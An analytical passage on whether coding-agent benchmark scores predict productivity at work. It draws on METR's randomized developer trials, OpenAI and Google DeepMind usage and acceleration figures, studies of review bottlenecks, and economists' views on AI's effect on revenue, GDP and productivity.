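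Native harnesses also go out of date quickly. At Qwen Code's rate of stable releases, a customer would install about 40 updates in six months, any of which could change the prompt, the tools or the default effort. A buyer who wants a current figure has to rerun the test, which is possible only if the evaluators published their tasks or the buyer has its own suitable tasks.

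## What happens when agents are used at work

To test how well a benchmark predicts agents' performance at work, a company could score eight coding agents on FrontierCode, then randomly assign its engineers' tasks to them for three months. It could then check whether agents with higher scores needed less of the engineers' time for each change that went into the product.

Without random assignment, engineers might give the hardest jobs to the agent they trusted most, and the best agent could end up with the worst record. The company would also have to block updates for three months, so that the agents in use stayed the same as the ones it had tested. Even then, with only eight agents, a correlation of 0.7 between score and outcome would have a 95 percent interval from about zero to 0.94, however many jobs each agent did.

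METR has run randomized trials that measure the outcome well, but they compare work with AI to work without it, so they can't show whether a higher-scoring agent would have helped more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on agents in daily use, but the companies' staff chose which jobs to delegate. This evidence helps show how much agents contribute at work, but it is only indirect evidence of whether benchmark scores predict that contribution.

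### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR's first trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is out of date, but its design is still a useful model. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

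The effect of AI is the relative change in average completion time:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI forbidden}]} - 1$$

Over 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

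Because the developers defined every task before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or code changes, and found increases of 14 to 51 percent. An AI tool can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. A laboratory experiment found a 56 percent speedup, but its participants wrote a very basic web server to pass tests they could see. Becker and colleagues see a similar weakness in benchmarks, whose tasks are typically self-contained and need little knowledge of the project.

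The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers already knew them well, and only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warn against concluding that AI tools were useless elsewhere. The developers also judged their own speed badly. That finding is the most likely to hold as the tools change, and it is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

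### Why the trial was hard to repeat

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable for a separate reason.

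By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

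Leaving a few such tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand or two with AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 percent. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no saving.

METR therefore believes its estimates probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), supports this. AI reduced task time by 6 percent over the whole sample, but by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers apparently had some sense of where AI would help, so the tasks they held back were probably among those with the largest savings.

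Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how many hours each took. Other developers told METR that the quality of their finished work, or the amount of documentation and tests, differed with and without AI, so the two groups of tasks did not result in equivalent work. Some developers failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

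METR is considering several new designs. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would prevent them from holding any back, but the tasks might again be artificial. Having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it would give them less reason to pick and choose among tasks, but even fewer might agree to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect. METR could also run shorter, more intensive trials and pay developers more.

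### What usage records can show

A company's own records avoid the recruitment problem because they cover people who already use agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each OpenAI researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the total is about 46 hours a day. Two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, so the total is weak evidence of how long any one agent worked without help. It could come from six agents that each ran for most of a working day, or from about 90 half-hour sessions.

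Records of human intervention are more informative. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports, from the company's September figures, that people still had to step in on more than half of the jobs that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 35 percent of such jobs alone in October, up from 13 percent in March.

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure between August and October. It also reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took substantial effort to correct. The time an agent saves therefore depends partly on how quickly somebody can find its mistakes.

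OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. People learn what a tool is good at and give it that kind of work, so a success rate in use reflects their choices as well as the agent's ability. The rate can even fall when the agent gets better, as in this invented example:

| | Success on routine jobs | Success on hard jobs | Share of delegated jobs that are routine | Success rate in use | Score on a benchmark with equal numbers of each |
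|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80% | 20% | 90% | 74% | 50% |
| New agent | 90% | 40% | 50% | 65% | 65% |

The new agent is better at both easy and hard jobs, and its benchmark score rises by 15 points. But because users now trust it with more of the hard jobs, its success rate in use falls by nine points. Someone who saw only the usage records might conclude that the update had made the agent worse.

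The merge rate, the share of an agent's code changes that a project accepts, has the same weakness. If a developer throws away three bad attempts and submits a fourth that is merged, the merge rate is 100 percent, although the agent succeeded once in four tries. The maintainers in METR's study rejected so many patches partly because nobody had filtered or revised the agents' work first. A merge rate from ordinary use measures the developer and the agent together, and is useful mainly to a team that wants to know how much review its agents' work will need.

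OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 percent of their team's computing power and 40 percent of its staff. In another poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The respondents use the agents every day, but they also work for the company that makes them. Their answers are opinions, and developers in METR's study were confident of a time saving that had not occurred.

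### Google DeepMind's two accounts

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. If writing code were the main limit on AI research, Google DeepMind's models should have started to improve much faster over that period.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the main figures. AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code. Engineers fully delegated 11.9 percent of code changes to agents in September, up from 7.5 percent in April, and about 88 percent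 still needed a human. These figures are compatible because the first measures how much of the code AI wrote, while the others measure how many changes needed a human. If an agent writes nearly all the lines in a change and an engineer corrects one of them, the change raises AI's share of the code but doesn't count as fully delegated.

DeepMind surveyed 12 senior staff and tracked its models on an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This 30 percent increase in pace is not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no change, but also with an acceleration that would matter a great deal if it lasted. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

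OpenAI's figures are similarly ambiguous. iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The 17 percent gap could be due to the different periods and data. Neither index can separate what agents contributed from the effect of more chips.

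Google's leaders have described the situation differently. Around the time of the October report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that the use of AI to improve AI was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He did not say how large the effect was, according to unwire.hk (2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*).

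Both accounts could be true. AI might do a large part of the work behind each new model while the pace of improvement stays the same, for instance because further improvements are getting harder to find. DeepMind has also released newer models since October, so the situation may have changed. Both accounts come from a company with an interest in the answer. A chief executive has reason to stress momentum, while the company would have to raise its risk rating if its safety report showed a clear acceleration. The October report deserves more weight because it includes numbers that could have shown a speed-up.

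### The stages that hold up the work

People at DeepMind still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out why a training run has gone wrong. If these stages limit the pace, faster coding mostly leaves more code waiting for someone's attention. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, writes that engineers there saw the bottleneck in their own work move from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

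*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence that, across many developers, AI's large gains on individual coding tasks shrink by the time software is released. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and several generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work without supervision. GitHub records the separate stages of a project, which made it possible to compare AI's effect on writing code with its effect on released software.

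They express the dependence between AI and people as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A value of zero means that the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25 for AI and human effort. In a standard production function with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for illustration, output Y depends on AI effort A and human effort H as follows:

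$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, output (Y) also starts at 1. Doubling AI effort raises output by 21 percent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 percent. Further increases would add almost nothing unless people also did more. A benchmark that tests only the agents' work could therefore show a tenfold gain when a company produces only about a quarter more software.

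Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose moderately across four large app marketplaces, but total usage did not rise. People have limited time for apps, so more apps won't necessarily mean more use. Usage is an incomplete measure of value, though, since a better app might do the same job in less time.

Checking agents' work on scientific software is hard to speed up because it requires scientific judgment. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a set of case studies by OpenAI and academic partners. One group used agents to help combine 15 quality-control tools for genetic data into a single program, which cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. Another group rebuilt a program that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome. In a test on yeast, the new version gave the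 same result as the old one for 99.8 percent of single-ended fragments. The agents in these projects couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, so someone who understands the biology still has to decide whether the remaining 0.2 percent matters.

### Fast-growing companies and small productivity gains

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than AI's measured effect on the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, report that firms that produce AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. They find that most firms use AI little or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. They completed most of the analysis in June.

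The economist Jared Bernstein put the AI industry's revenue at just under $300 billion in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. He compared this with more than $1 trillion of capital spending since 2024, and estimated that the industry would need revenue of $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment. The same month, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, described the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

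Revenue is price multiplied by the amount sold, and either can change without any change in what agents can do. Epoch AI estimated that the price of achieving a given benchmark score typically falls 13-fold in a year. If the price of some kind of work fell at that rate and customers bought ten times as much of it, revenue from that work would fall by 23 percent, even though the agents were just as capable. Revenue can also rise because companies are paying to find out whether agents are useful. Revenue is therefore better evidence of what customers expect or value than of what agents can do.

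GDP is an even less direct measure of capability. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. Data-centre spending had risen by 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to US output. Furman deliberately left any productivity gain from using AI out of the simulation. The 0.6 percent rise would therefore have been the same even if the agents running in those data centres had been useless, provided that investors had still spent the money and share prices had still gone up.

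GDP also omits some of the benefits. RAND, a research organisation, points out that people use many chatbots free of charge, so GDP misses most of the value they get from them. Statisticians also find it hard to account for rapid improvements in quality. If an accountant charges the same fee for a more thorough report, measured output may not change.

Slow adoption can hide even large gains. If agents save 30 percent of the time on a fifth of the work in a tenth of firms, and those firms are of average size and productivity, the total saving is 0.6 percent of working time (0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10). Spread over two or three years, that would be difficult to find in national statistics, because productivity also moves with the business cycle. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent US productivity growth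 of roughly 2.5 percent a year does not look like a technology boom once it is adjusted for the business cycle.

A firm's productivity can also fall at first. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports comments from July in which Furman divided firms into three groups. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little so far, so they use more hours for the same output. Most have not adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and have gained a lot. Economists call an initial loss followed by a gain a J-curve. Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, disagreed in the same article and found no sign of an "AI miracle" in the data for 2024 and 2025.

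The J-curve is a reasonable account of how a new technology spreads, but it is hard to refute because almost any disappointing figure could be the bottom of the curve. It would be more convincing if firms that adopted agents early outperformed similar firms that did not, but national statistics can't show whether they do.

Better models may also matter less to the economy than their benchmark scores suggest. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), Furman compares the leading AI companies to carmakers that keep raising their cars' top speed. Most drivers don't care about the difference between 400 and 500 miles an hour, but racing drivers do, just as security specialists and some researchers care about having the very best model. He expects the economy as a whole to depend more on how people use AI in their jobs. If, as he believes, firms are using only a small part of what existing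 models can do, output could keep rising for years after benchmark scores stopped improving.
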